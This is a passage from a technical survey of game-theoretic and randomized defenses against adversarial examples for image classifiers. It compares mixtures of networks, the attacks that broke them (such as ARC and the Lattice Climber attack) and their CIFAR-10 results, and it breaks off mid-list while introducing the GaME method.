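Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can beat any single classifier h₁ in their game. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, chooses a classifier h₂ that does best against this attack, and uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. The two classifiers disagree near the boundary, so an attack that relies on h₁'s mistake there fails whenever the defender draws h₂. Adding h₂ also creates new vulnerabilities, but attacks on these succeed only when the defender draws h₂. In the paper's illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against an equal mixture.

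The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. In the proof, the improvement is 1 − α times a certain share of the inputs, so it is always smaller than λ. The usual image tests impose no penalty on the attacker for altering an image, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks to zero as λ does.

The training method follows the theorem closely:

1. Train a network by adversarial training with 20-step PGD.
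2. Attack the training images to fool this network, and save the results.
3. Train another network on the saved images in the ordinary way.
4. Use the adversarially trained network 80% of the time and the added one 20% of the time.

Pinot and colleagues tested the mixture on CIFAR-10 with a 100-step PGD attack adapted to both networks and the exact probability of choosing each. The mixture had a robust accuracy of 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network, but its clean accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's robust accuracy was 40%, compared with 26% for the single network.

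The 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the choice of baseline. The adversarially trained network in the 55% mixture was not the baseline network and scored 46% on its own, so adding the other network accounts for nine points.

Even nine points is probably an overestimate. On the 46% of images where the adversarially trained network withstands attack, a perfect attacker would fool the added network instead, leaving an accuracy of 80%. On the other 54%, it would fool the adversarially trained network, leaving at most 20%. The mixture's robust accuracy is then at most 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.2, or about 48%. This assumes the added network is as easy to fool as an ordinary one, which is likely because it was trained on a fixed set of altered images. Later attacks lowered the reported robustness of such mixtures.

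### Why the attacker randomizes too

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players randomize. In their example, inputs lie on a line and the two classes are equally common. Class −1 is always at 0, and class +1 is at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by at most 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 only for inputs below −1/2, and f₂ only for inputs above 1/2.

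The attacker always moves class +1 to 0, which fools both classifiers. It still has to decide where to send class −1. The robust accuracies are:

| | Move class −1 to −1 | Move class −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0% | 50% |
| f₂ | 50% | 0% |

This game is matching pennies with smaller payoffs. A defender who flips a coin gets 25% under either attack. If the attacker always moved class −1 to the right, the defender could switch to f₁ and get 50%, so the attacker has to flip a coin as well.

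The attacker needs randomness only if it has to commit first. Meunier and colleagues show that there is always a single best perturbation for each input against a known mixture of classifiers. Testing a mixed defense with deterministic attacks, as Pinot and colleagues did, is therefore no weaker in principle than testing it with randomized ones.

### No duality gap

The duality gap is the difference between the loss the defender can guarantee by moving first and the loss the attacker can guarantee by moving first. By von Neumann's theorem, this gap is zero for finite games with mixed strategies. Meunier and colleagues prove that it is also zero in the adversarial examples game, where both players have infinitely many strategies.

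Their proof describes an attack by the altered data it produces. Choosing randomly between two permitted attacks gives another permitted attack, so the attacker's options form a convex set. This set also contains all its limits. Because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, a minimax theorem by Ky Fan then applies, provided the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. Misclassification by an ordinary neural network meets these conditions if ties count as errors, even though accuracy is not continuous enough for the 2020 convergence theorem on double oracle.

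The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only get arbitrarily close to one. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate equilibria in general, and exact ones when the defender mixes a finite list of classifiers. It doesn't establish how many classifiers a good mixture needs or provide a way to find them.

### Finding the best weights for a fixed list

The first algorithm of Meunier and colleagues takes n trained classifiers as given and looks for the best probabilities p. It starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

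1. Ask an oracle for the best attack on the current mixture.
2. Compute each classifier's average loss gₖ under this attack.
3. Replace p with p − ηg, where η is a small step size, and move the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

This is a subgradient method, a form of gradient descent for functions with sharp corners. The mixture's worst-case loss has corners because the best attack can change abruptly as the probabilities change. If the largest possible loss is M and the oracle's attack gives each classifier's loss to within δ of its value under a true best attack, the best mixture found in T steps is within

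2δ + 2M√n / √T

of the optimum. With four classifiers, an exact oracle and a maximum loss of 1, getting within five percentage points takes 6,400 steps by this formula, and getting within one point takes 160,000. Each step attacks the whole dataset. More steps don't reduce the error from an imperfect oracle, and for PGD nobody knows δ. An exact oracle is out of reach too, because finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even when all the classifiers are linear.

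Their other algorithm avoids the oracle by sampling m random perturbations of each input and combining the mixture's expected losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ on them into a "soft" maximum:

τ · ln[ (1/m) Σ exp(ℓⱼ / τ) ]

This formula comes from adding an entropy term that rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many perturbations. When τ is small, the formula's value is close to the largest loss. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it gives 0.79 at τ = 0.1 and 0.89 at τ = 0.01. The formula is smooth in the classifiers' probabilities, so an accelerated gradient method converges faster, with an error proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/√T.

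The sampling is now the difficult part. The error bound contains the factor exp(M/τ), which is about 22,000 for M = 1 and τ = 0.1. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of one percentage point with four classifiers would require almost seven trillion perturbations per image. Random changes to a photograph rarely fool a network, so for CIFAR-10 Meunier and colleagues replaced them with the results of five short PGD runs. This is practical, but it relies on an approximate oracle again.

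### Training the networks and the weights together

A fixed list of networks is of little use if the same perturbation fools every network on it. For images, Meunier and colleagues therefore also train the networks, using a method that reduces to ordinary adversarial training when there is only one network. For each batch, they use PGD to find perturbations that fool the current mixture, then train one randomly chosen network for one step on the perturbed images. After about 50 such steps per network, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of choosing each network.

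They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks, a common medium-sized design. Each mixture beat the single network by more than one percentage point of robust accuracy, with no loss of clean accuracy. The comparison used the better of two runs for each setting, so the gain in robust accuracy is uncertain. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took about twelve times as long.

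An extra test with five networks shows that evaluating with a weak attack can lead to choosing a less robust model. Under 20-step PGD, the mixture was most robust at epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger 100-step attack, however, it scored lower at epoch 198 (45.3%) than at epoch 101 (47.6%).

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also describes training a fixed number of networks, but with everything updated in each iteration. Every network takes a gradient step on attacked images. The algorithm then multiplies each network's probability by exp(−η′ × its loss) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so networks with lower losses become more likely to be chosen. The attacker draws its perturbations at random, favoring those with high loss, in practice by running PGD with a little random noise added at each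 step.

They prove that exploitability, measured in loss, falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the running time. The proof covers an idealized version that runs in continuous time and starts with some probability on every possible setting of the weights. To reach this rate, the networks must change so slowly that their total movement shrinks as T grows, and nearly all the progress comes from shifting probability toward good networks that were there from the start. An actual run begins with two to four untrained networks, so it has to make progress by training them. The idealized attacker also responds to the average of all past mixtures, while the CIFAR version responds only to the current one. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about the networks in the experiments.

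### What the mixtures gained

Xie and colleagues compared all three methods with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked each model with two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. One version increases cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other increases DLR, which is based on differences between the network's raw class scores. The last column gives the accuracy under both attacks combined.

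| Method | Networks | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6% | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | 81.1% | 50.9% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 4 | 81.6% | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

Pinot and colleagues' method had the highest score under the cross-entropy attack and the lowest under the DLR attack. Its training images came from an attack on cross-entropy, so the added network had learned to resist such attacks. Against both attacks together, the method did worse than a single network.

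The four networks of Xie and colleagues gained 1.8 points over a single network, and each training iteration took more than four times as long. On CIFAR-100, they gained 2.3 points, reaching 25.5%, while the method of Meunier and colleagues gained one point. Some of these gains could come from better training rather than from mixing, since the comparison does not include the best individual network in each mixture. It also does not include a single larger network trained with the same amount of compute, and Meunier and colleagues found in a separate test that a wider network can be more robust.

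Training the classifiers matters more than reweighting them, because even the best mixture of poor classifiers is a poor defense. In a small synthetic test with two classes, Xie and colleagues gave the two reweighting algorithms 20 random linear classifiers. Both did much worse than the methods that also trained their classifiers, and the results varied widely from run to run.

### How the algorithms differ from double oracle

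Like double oracle, these algorithms respond to a mixture of defenses instead of only the latest one. They differ in what they keep and how they set the probabilities:

| Method | Set of defenses | Probabilities | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | Grows every round | Solution of the payoff table | All kept |
| Pinot and colleagues | Two networks, or one more per round | Chosen in advance | Discarded |
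| Meunier and colleagues | Fixed number | Gradient steps | Discarded |
| Xie and colleagues | Fixed number | Raised for low loss | Discarded |

The method of Pinot and colleagues comes closest to growing a set of classifiers. In an extended version, which they describe but don't test, each round attacks the current mixture and adds a network trained on the resulting adversarial examples. The new network gets a preset probability, such as 20%, and the older ones share the rest in their existing proportions. Trying a different probability means retraining every network from the third onward. Double oracle doesn't need this trial and error, because it computes the probabilities from the payoff table.

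Discarding old attacks saves memory but removes double oracle's protection against going in circles.

The reweighting algorithm resembles the "single oracle" algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, except that theirs stores every strategy the oracle returns and solves a linear program. With four fixed classifiers, their algorithm would probably need far fewer attacks than the thousands of gradient steps in the bound.

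None of the three methods searches for the defender's best response to a stored mixture of attacks, so none provides double oracle's upper bound U. Their tests estimate how well a mixture of classifiers withstands known attacks, but not how much better another defense could do.

### When a single classifier does as well

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe a game with an equilibrium that doesn't require randomness. The classifier is fixed, and each player adds a change of limited size to the input. The defender must choose its change without knowing the input. Near each input x, the classifier's score f is linear, so with an attack a and a defensive shift d the score becomes

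f(x) + ∇f(x) · a + ∇f(x) · d.

The attack and the defense contribute separate terms to the payoff. The attacker's best move is therefore a full-size step against the gradient, whatever the defender does, and the players don't cycle through responses to each other. The defender then looks for the shift that protects the most inputs. Pal and Vidal let the defender choose at random among equally good shifts, though always using one of the best shifts works equally well. They call this random choice randomized smoothing, a term that usually refers to adding Gaussian noise.

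They tested the defense on every pair of classes in two datasets of small images. It raised average accuracy under the gradient attack from 53% to 71% on handwritten digits and from 47% to 67% on pictures of clothing. These figures are for a linearized copy of each network. On a real network with curved boundaries, the attacker's best move can depend on the defender's, so the argument no longer holds.

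Randomness is also unnecessary when the classes are far enough apart. Meunier and colleagues show that if any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible input makes no errors, with or without an attack. Photographs may well meet this condition, since a person can still recognize the object after a change of 8/255. But nobody has the complete set of possible photographs of each class that this classifier requires.

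With two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given mixture if the attacker is not penalized for perturbing inputs. Suppose the mixture answers +1 with probability h(x), and consider the deterministic rule that answers +1 when h(x) is above a threshold t and −1 otherwise. If the attacker can push h down to 0.7 for an input of class +1, the mixture is wrong 30% of the time. The threshold rule is wrong only if t is 0.7 or more, which is true of 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for class −1. The average robust accuracy over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's, so at least one threshold rule matches or beats the mixture.

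In the example with f₁ and f₂, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with 0% robust accuracy. Thresholds of 1/2 or more give a classifier that always answers −1 and scores 50%, twice the mixture's score. The two coin flips are an equilibrium only if the defender is limited to f₁ and f₂. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker incurs the full penalty for an attack even if it works only part of the time against a mixture. But a threshold rule has to run every network on each input, while a mixed defense runs only the one it draws.

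With three classes, mixing can beat every deterministic classifier. Suppose one input from each class sits at a corner of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move them far enough for any two to meet, but not all three. Wherever two can meet, a deterministic classifier can be right about only one of them. If it is right about one input at both of its meeting places, the other two can be attacked successfully, so the best robust accuracy is one-third. A classifier that picks the clockwise neighbor's class at each meeting place scores 0%, because every input is misclassified at one of its two meeting places. The same is true of a classifier that picks the counterclockwise neighbor's class. An equal mixture of the two scores 50%, because exactly one of them is right about each input at each meeting place.

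CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class result doesn't rule out a gain from mixing there. But such triangles exist only if the attacker can make images of different classes identical, which seems rare at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A more likely reason to mix is that training finds only imperfect networks. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives a condition of this kind: randomizing helps in the worst case when a model class contains several equally good functions and no single input makes them all fail.

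A classifier can also be randomized without mixing whole networks. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the image before a single network classifies it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the network receives almost the same distribution of inputs for the original and altered images. With noise of standard deviation σ and an attack of Euclidean size r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), accuracy can fall by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = σ = 0.5, that is 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the paper's models achieved over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 45% against attacks of size 0.5. The guarantee covers every attack of that size, including untried ones, but the size is small, since changing every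 pixel value by 8/255 amounts to about 1.7.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to remove the randomness from a randomized classifier. The defender draws the random choices once in advance, runs the classifier with each, and takes a majority vote. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. An attacker can alter a CIFAR-10 image in 17³⁰⁷² ways, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700, so a defense based on noise could need thousands of runs per image.

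For a mixture of a few networks, the defender can weight each network's vote by its probability instead of picking one network at random. If networks with 60% of the weight are right under every perturbation of an image, the vote is always right, while the mixture is right only 60% of the time. If the attacker can reduce the weight of the correct networks to 40%, the vote may always be wrong. In the 80/20 mixture of Pinot and colleagues, the adversarially trained network would decide every vote, so the added network would have no effect.

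## The best attack on a random choice of classifiers (2019–2023)

The 55% robust accuracy that Pinot and colleagues reported for their two-network mixture was too high, because their attack missed perturbations that would have fooled it. Double oracle has the same weakness, as the example with the missed attack a3 showed. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers worked out why a random choice of classifiers is hard to attack well, and better attacks eliminated the gains of the best-known early mixture.

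### One region for each combination of answers

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies an attacker who faces n trained classifiers with k possible labels. Each classifier gives every point in the input space one label, so the combinations of labels divide the space into at most kⁿ regions. All points in a region do the same damage, so the attacker needs to consider only one permitted point from each region.

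If the classifiers are linear, each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides. The attacker can find the point in it closest to the original image by minimizing the squared length of the perturbation, a quadratic function, subject to linear constraints. To compute an exact best response, the attacker does this for all kⁿ polytopes, discards those too far away to reach, and chooses the most damaging of the rest.

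Suppose an image has two pixels, and the attacker changes them by v₁ and v₂. Classifier A is right as long as 1 − v₁ is positive, and classifier B as long as 1 − v₂ is positive. With two classifiers and two labels, there are 2² = 4 regions:

| Region | Nearest point | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only A wrong | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Only B wrong | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both wrong | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

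If the length limit is 1.2, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both. Against a defender who uses A 60% of the time, the best response is to fool A, which leaves 40% accuracy. With a limit of 1.5, the attacker can fool both, and accuracy drops to zero.

With ten classifiers and ten labels, each image has 10¹⁰ polytopes, and searching them at a millisecond each would take 116 days. The problem is NP-hard in general, but Perdomo and Singer prove that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of linear classifiers stays fixed as the images get larger. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so even finding the nearest point in a single region is intractable.

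### The same algorithm with two oracles

Perdomo and Singer compute an equilibrium between the classifiers and the perturbations of one image using multiplicative weights, the kind of reweighting that Xie and colleagues later applied to networks. In each round, the oracle returns the best perturbation against the current mixture of classifiers, and the classifiers that this perturbation fools become less likely to be drawn. The final attack draws at random from all the perturbations found, because the attacker has to commit first.

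The algorithm comes within δ of the value after a number of rounds proportional to ln(n)/δ², where n is the number of classifiers. Ignoring constants, that is about 640 rounds for five classifiers and a δ of five percentage points, though the algorithm took far fewer in practice.

When an exact oracle is too slow, Perdomo and Singer use PGD on a "reverse hinge" loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this loss equals the score of the correct label while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. PGD lowers the weighted sum of these losses. If some permitted perturbation fools every classifier, PGD provably brings this sum as close to zero as desired. Otherwise, it can fail. In the two-pixel example with a limit of 1.2, the sum is lowest at about (0.85, 0.85), where both classifiers are still right.

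One experiment used five linear classifiers for the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2. Each was trained with a random 75% of the pixels blanked out, so that they would rely on different parts of the image. Another experiment used five ready-made ImageNet networks without defenses. Each experiment used 100 images that all five classifiers labeled correctly. The scores below take the highest accuracy among the five classifiers on each image, then average it over the images, so a fixed perturbation succeeds on an image only if it fools all five.

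| Attack | Linear classifiers | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack designed for one classifier | 100% | 99% |
| Attack on the average of the classifiers | 55% | 55% |
| One response to an equal mixture | 30% (exact) | 36% (PGD) |
| Multiplicative weights with PGD | 52% | 24% |
| Multiplicative weights with exact oracle | 17% | – |

With the same linear classifiers and update rule, the computed attack left an accuracy of 17% with the exact oracle and 52% with PGD. Using PGD alone would have overestimated the defender's accuracy under the best attack by 35 points. A single exact response produced a stronger attack than many rounds with PGD. There is no exact result for ImageNet, so accuracy under the best attack there may be well below 24%.

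### Attacking models the attacker has never seen

Perdomo and Singer's attacker knows all the classifiers. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker knows only what type of model the defender uses. They train a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for any image, against a classifier that learns from the altered images at the same time:

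max over g of min over f of E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ]

Here g is the generator, f the classifier and z a random input that lets the generator vary its attacks. At equilibrium, the generator's attacks are the best ones against the classifier that is hardest to fool. The proof requires a convex set of classifiers, but networks with a fixed architecture don't form one.

On CIFAR-10, a generator trained against a ResNet-18 raised the error rate of VGG-16 networks, which have a different design, from 11% to 94%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. Against the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, it raised the error rate only from 13% to 22%, while PGD with full access to such a model fooled it on 54% of images. Training against a whole class of models therefore produced strong attacks on ordinary networks, but its attacks on a robust network fell well short of a best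 response.

### Why averaging the gradients can fail

The usual attack on a mixture runs PGD on its expected loss, following a weighted average of the classifiers' gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that this attack can fail to find a successful perturbation even when one exists. For linear classifiers, each step is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier, which may not resemble any classifier in the mixture.

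In the two-pixel example, A's gradient points along the first pixel and B's along the second, so their average points diagonally. With a limit of 1.2, PGD ends at about (0.85, 0.85) and fools neither classifier. An evaluator would report 100% robust accuracy for an equal mixture, when the true figure is 50%.

More PGD steps would not help, because PGD maximizes average cross-entropy, which is 0.62 at (0.85, 0.85) and only 0.56 at (1.2, 0), where A is wrong. The loss can rise as both classifiers get closer to an error, but accuracy changes only when one of them makes an error. PGD can also stop moving if two classifiers have opposite gradients that cancel out.

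Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, deals with one classifier at a time:

1. Take the classifiers in order of probability, starting with the one the defender uses most.
2. Estimate the shortest way to fool the current classifier, and add a push in that direction to the existing perturbation.
3. Scale the result to fit the limit, and keep it only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise.

For neural networks, ARC repeats this in small steps and treats each network as linear around the current image. With two-class linear classifiers that all label the original image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them, if one exists, but it may not find the most damaging one.

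### How far the scores fell

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained two-network mixtures using the method of Pinot and colleagues and attacked them in both ways. They limited perturbations to 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets, which include SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaged gradients | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
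| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

ARC lowered the mixtures' scores by 14 to 20 points, to below the scores of the single networks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the single networks were attacked with PGD instead of ARC. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also used ARC on ResNet-20 mixtures with different probabilities, and the most robust choice was always to use only the adversarially trained network.

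The weak attack therefore produced the wrong strategy as well as the wrong score. When Dbouk and Shanbhag used the averaged-gradient attack to choose the probabilities, the search assigned about 90% to the adversarially trained network and 10% to the added one. A double oracle run with the same attack would have the same problem, and its lower bound L would be at least 20 points too high for the ResNet-20 mixture.

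Making PGD more thorough did not reveal the error. The reported accuracy of the ResNet-20 mixture rose from 61.1% to 62.8% with a random starting point, and to 63.0% with ten restarts. The restarts found perturbations that had a higher expected loss but fooled the networks less often, as in the two-pixel example. Stable accuracy under more PGD steps and restarts is therefore weak evidence that a mixture is robust.

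Another test used three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give each network different weaknesses. A perturbation designed for one network fooled it every time, but the other two were still right on about 87% of images. If the attacker could use only such perturbations, an equal mixture of the three would have an accuracy of about 58%. The averaged-gradient attack reduced this to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. Testing whether attacks on one network carry over to others is thus a poor way to show that classifiers have separate weaknesses, because other perturbations can fool several networks at once.

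*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) broke the same two-network defense independently.

### When a random ensemble can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag followed up in 2023 with conditions under which random mixtures do help. With two classifiers, the best choice is either a 50/50 mixture or the better classifier alone. If a search picks 90/10 as the only best mixture, that suggests the attack is missing some adversarial examples.

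With three classifiers, checking ten mixtures is enough: each classifier alone, each pair in equal shares, all three in equal shares, and the three ways to give one classifier 50% and the others 25% each. For larger sets, Dbouk and Shanbhag use a subgradient method like that of Meunier and colleagues.

They also derive the best result that any mixture could achieve. Sort the classifiers by the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each one, η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. The mixture's error rate under attack is then at least

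min over k of ηₖ / k.

If four classifiers each fail on half the inputs, a mixture of them might in theory fail on only 12.5%. This would happen only if, on every vulnerable input, the attacker could fool just one classifier at a time.

The bound shows that the early scores in the table above were too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that the attacker can always fool the network that Pinot and colleagues' method adds, so η₂ = 1. A mixture of this network and the first one then fails on at least η₁ or 50% of inputs, whichever is smaller. For ResNet-18, η₁ is at least 48.3%, so no choice of probabilities could give a robust accuracy above 51.7%, but the accuracy measured with the averaged-gradient attack was 61.6%.

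A random mixture also guarantees an error rate under attack no higher than that of its worst member, so choosing at random among equally robust networks is at least as robust as using any one of them. An ordinary ensemble, which averages the networks' scores and answers with the highest, lacks this guarantee because an attacker may be able to push the average to a wrong answer more often than it can fool any single member. This doesn't make ordinary ensembles worse in practice.

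### Training networks for a random mixture

The 2023 training method, BARRE, adds one network at a time:

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy its weights to start the next network.
3. For each batch, attack the whole mixture, including the new network, and train only the new network on the altered images.
4. Recalculate the probabilities every few passes through the data.
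5. Repeat from step 2, copying the latest network each time.

BARRE differs from the method of Pinot and colleagues mainly in that it attacks the new network while training it. Like double oracle, it keeps its old defenses and recalculates their probabilities, but it doesn't store old attacks.

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared it on CIFAR-10 with a random choice among networks adversarially trained separately, from different starting weights. They used ARC for all tests. Each mixture had five networks, or four for ResNet-18.

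| Network | Single | Trained separately | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

BARRE gained between 3.4 and 5.4 points over a single network. Most of that came from having several robust networks, since training them separately already gained 2.7 to 3.8 points. If the four ResNet-18 networks were about equally robust, the theoretical bound would allow an error rate as low as around 13%, but the measured rate was 48%. Evidently, most perturbations that fool one network fool others too.

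The stronger argument for mixing is the amount of computation per prediction. MRBoost, the method in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, trains an ordinary ensemble that runs every network on each image. BARRE's mixture runs only one. With four networks each, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Method | Clean | Robust | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | MRBoost | 77.0% | 46.3% | 324 million |
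| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 76.0% | 46.4% | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1 | MRBoost | 80.1% | 49.4% | 1.2 billion |
| MobileNetV1 | BARRE | 79.5% | 49.4% | 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | MRBoost | 85.1% | 52.2% | 4.4 billion |
| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 83.5% | 52.1% | 1.1 billion |

The random mixtures were as robust as the ensembles and used a quarter of the computation, but their clean accuracy was 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. They saved no memory, because the defender has to store all four networks either way.

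A mixture of small networks can also replace a larger one. Four ResNet-20s matched the 46% robust accuracy of a single MobileNetV1 with about a quarter of the operations, though their clean accuracy was three points lower. Four MobileNetV1s were slightly more robust than a single ResNet-18 and used less than a third of the operations. Such mixtures could be useful on a device with enough storage but little processing power.

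It is less clear whether an ordinary ensemble is better than a single network of the same total size. In the MRBoost experiments, five ResNet-18s trained one after another reached 54.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. ResNet-152, a deeper network with slightly more parameters than the five combined, reached 52.3%. Dbouk and Shanbhag object that larger networks with ordinary adversarial training can match MRBoost's robustness using the same amount of computation.

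### A stronger attack than ARC

ARC can fail too, by missing a perturbation that fools several classifiers at once. In the two-pixel example with a limit of 1.5, it first moves to (1.5, 0), which fools A. Its formula then proposes roughly (0.66, 1.35), which fools B but no longer A, so the reported accuracy of an equal mixture stays at 50%. Averaging the gradients leads directly to (1.06, 1.06), which fools both.

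*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) combines the two approaches. The attack keeps a pool of classifiers that the current perturbation fools. It tries to add one classifier at a time by running PGD on the summed reverse hinge loss of the whole pool, and drops the new classifier if it can't fool them all together. For two-class linear classifiers, it provably ends with a pool to which no other classifier can be added, though that pool may not be the most damaging one.

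With a perturbation limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, the published BARRE mixture of five ResNet-20s had a robust accuracy of 50.6% under averaged gradients, 49.9% under ARC and 46.1% under the new attack. A mixture of five separately trained networks from another project scored 47.2%, 49.2% and 42.7%. BARRE was more robust under all three attacks, but the new attack lowered its accuracy 3.8 points further than ARC did, and the other mixture's 6.5 points further.

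No attack was best in every case. On eight networks trained with GAL, another method for giving networks different weaknesses, the averaged-gradient attack cut accuracy to 3.9%, compared with 11.7% for ARC and 15.9% for the new attack. The attacker's oracle in double oracle could run all three and keep the most damaging perturbation for each image.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that mixtures often do no better than one network, and point out that BARRE's five ResNet-20s score about the same as a single ResNet-20 from Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 work. That comparison is rough because the scores come from different training runs, attacks and perturbation limits. A fairer test would run the new attack on BARRE's first network alone.

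### Attackers who can try again

All of these scores are based on one attack attempt per image. If an attack works half the time on each independent draw, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker only needs to know whether the last attempt worked.

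A mixture is guaranteed to be at least as robust as its weakest network if the attacker has one attempt, but at most as robust as that network if attempts are unlimited, because the attacker can prepare a perturbation for the weakest network and keep submitting it until the defender draws that network. In a 90/10 mixture, a perturbation that fools only the rarely used network has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try, 65% within ten tries and 90% within 22.

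Lucas and colleagues compared randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The random version's accuracy kept falling as the attacker made more attempts, even with the standard 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed constant.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise makes a defense easier to fool in a single attempt. It made almost no difference for smoothing with at least five copies, or for a defense that cleans up the image with an energy-based model. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image, was an exception. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three were enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. They emphasize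 that most of the robustness survived without randomness, but a loss of 21 points is large. The experiment doesn't show whether randomness protects the model or only makes PGD less effective.

Fixed defenses are easier to check for this kind of error. Lucas and colleagues propose a search over a regular grid in a small slice of the space around an image, where the slice has one to six dimensions. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, PGD is unreliable for that defense. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image. On a network defended by k-Winners-Take-All, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images, 20 runs found 91%, and the grid search found 95%.

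RobustBench takes a similar view and excludes defenses that make random choices while classifying, because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. This keeps mixed defenses off the leaderboard, even if they perform well.

A defender could try to prevent repeated draws by using a secret function of the image to choose the network, so that the same image always goes to the same network. The attacker could get around this by changing one pixel value by a single unit, which would usually trigger a new draw and barely affect the attack. Limiting the number of attempts would work better, if the defender can tell which attempts come from the same attacker.

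## Mixing existing image defenses by linear program: GaME (2022)

Random mixtures of similar networks gained little, because most perturbations that fool one ResNet also fool another. Defenses that work in different ways might share fewer weaknesses. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues mixed several kinds of existing defenses. Their method, GaME, measures how well each defense performs against each attack in a set, then solves the resulting payoff table with the usual linear program. It requires no further training, but it solves only one restricted game and does not include a search for attacks or defenses that would do better against the solution.

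The paper has three versions with different results. The first, from November 2022, includes the full payoff table. The April 2023 revision adds detectors, which can reject an input instead of classifying it, and the 2025 journal version adds a much stronger single model.

### How rarely attacks carry over

The first version tests nine defenses of four types:

- Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies randomly chosen changes to an image, in random order, before classifying it. The three variants apply one, five and ten changes.
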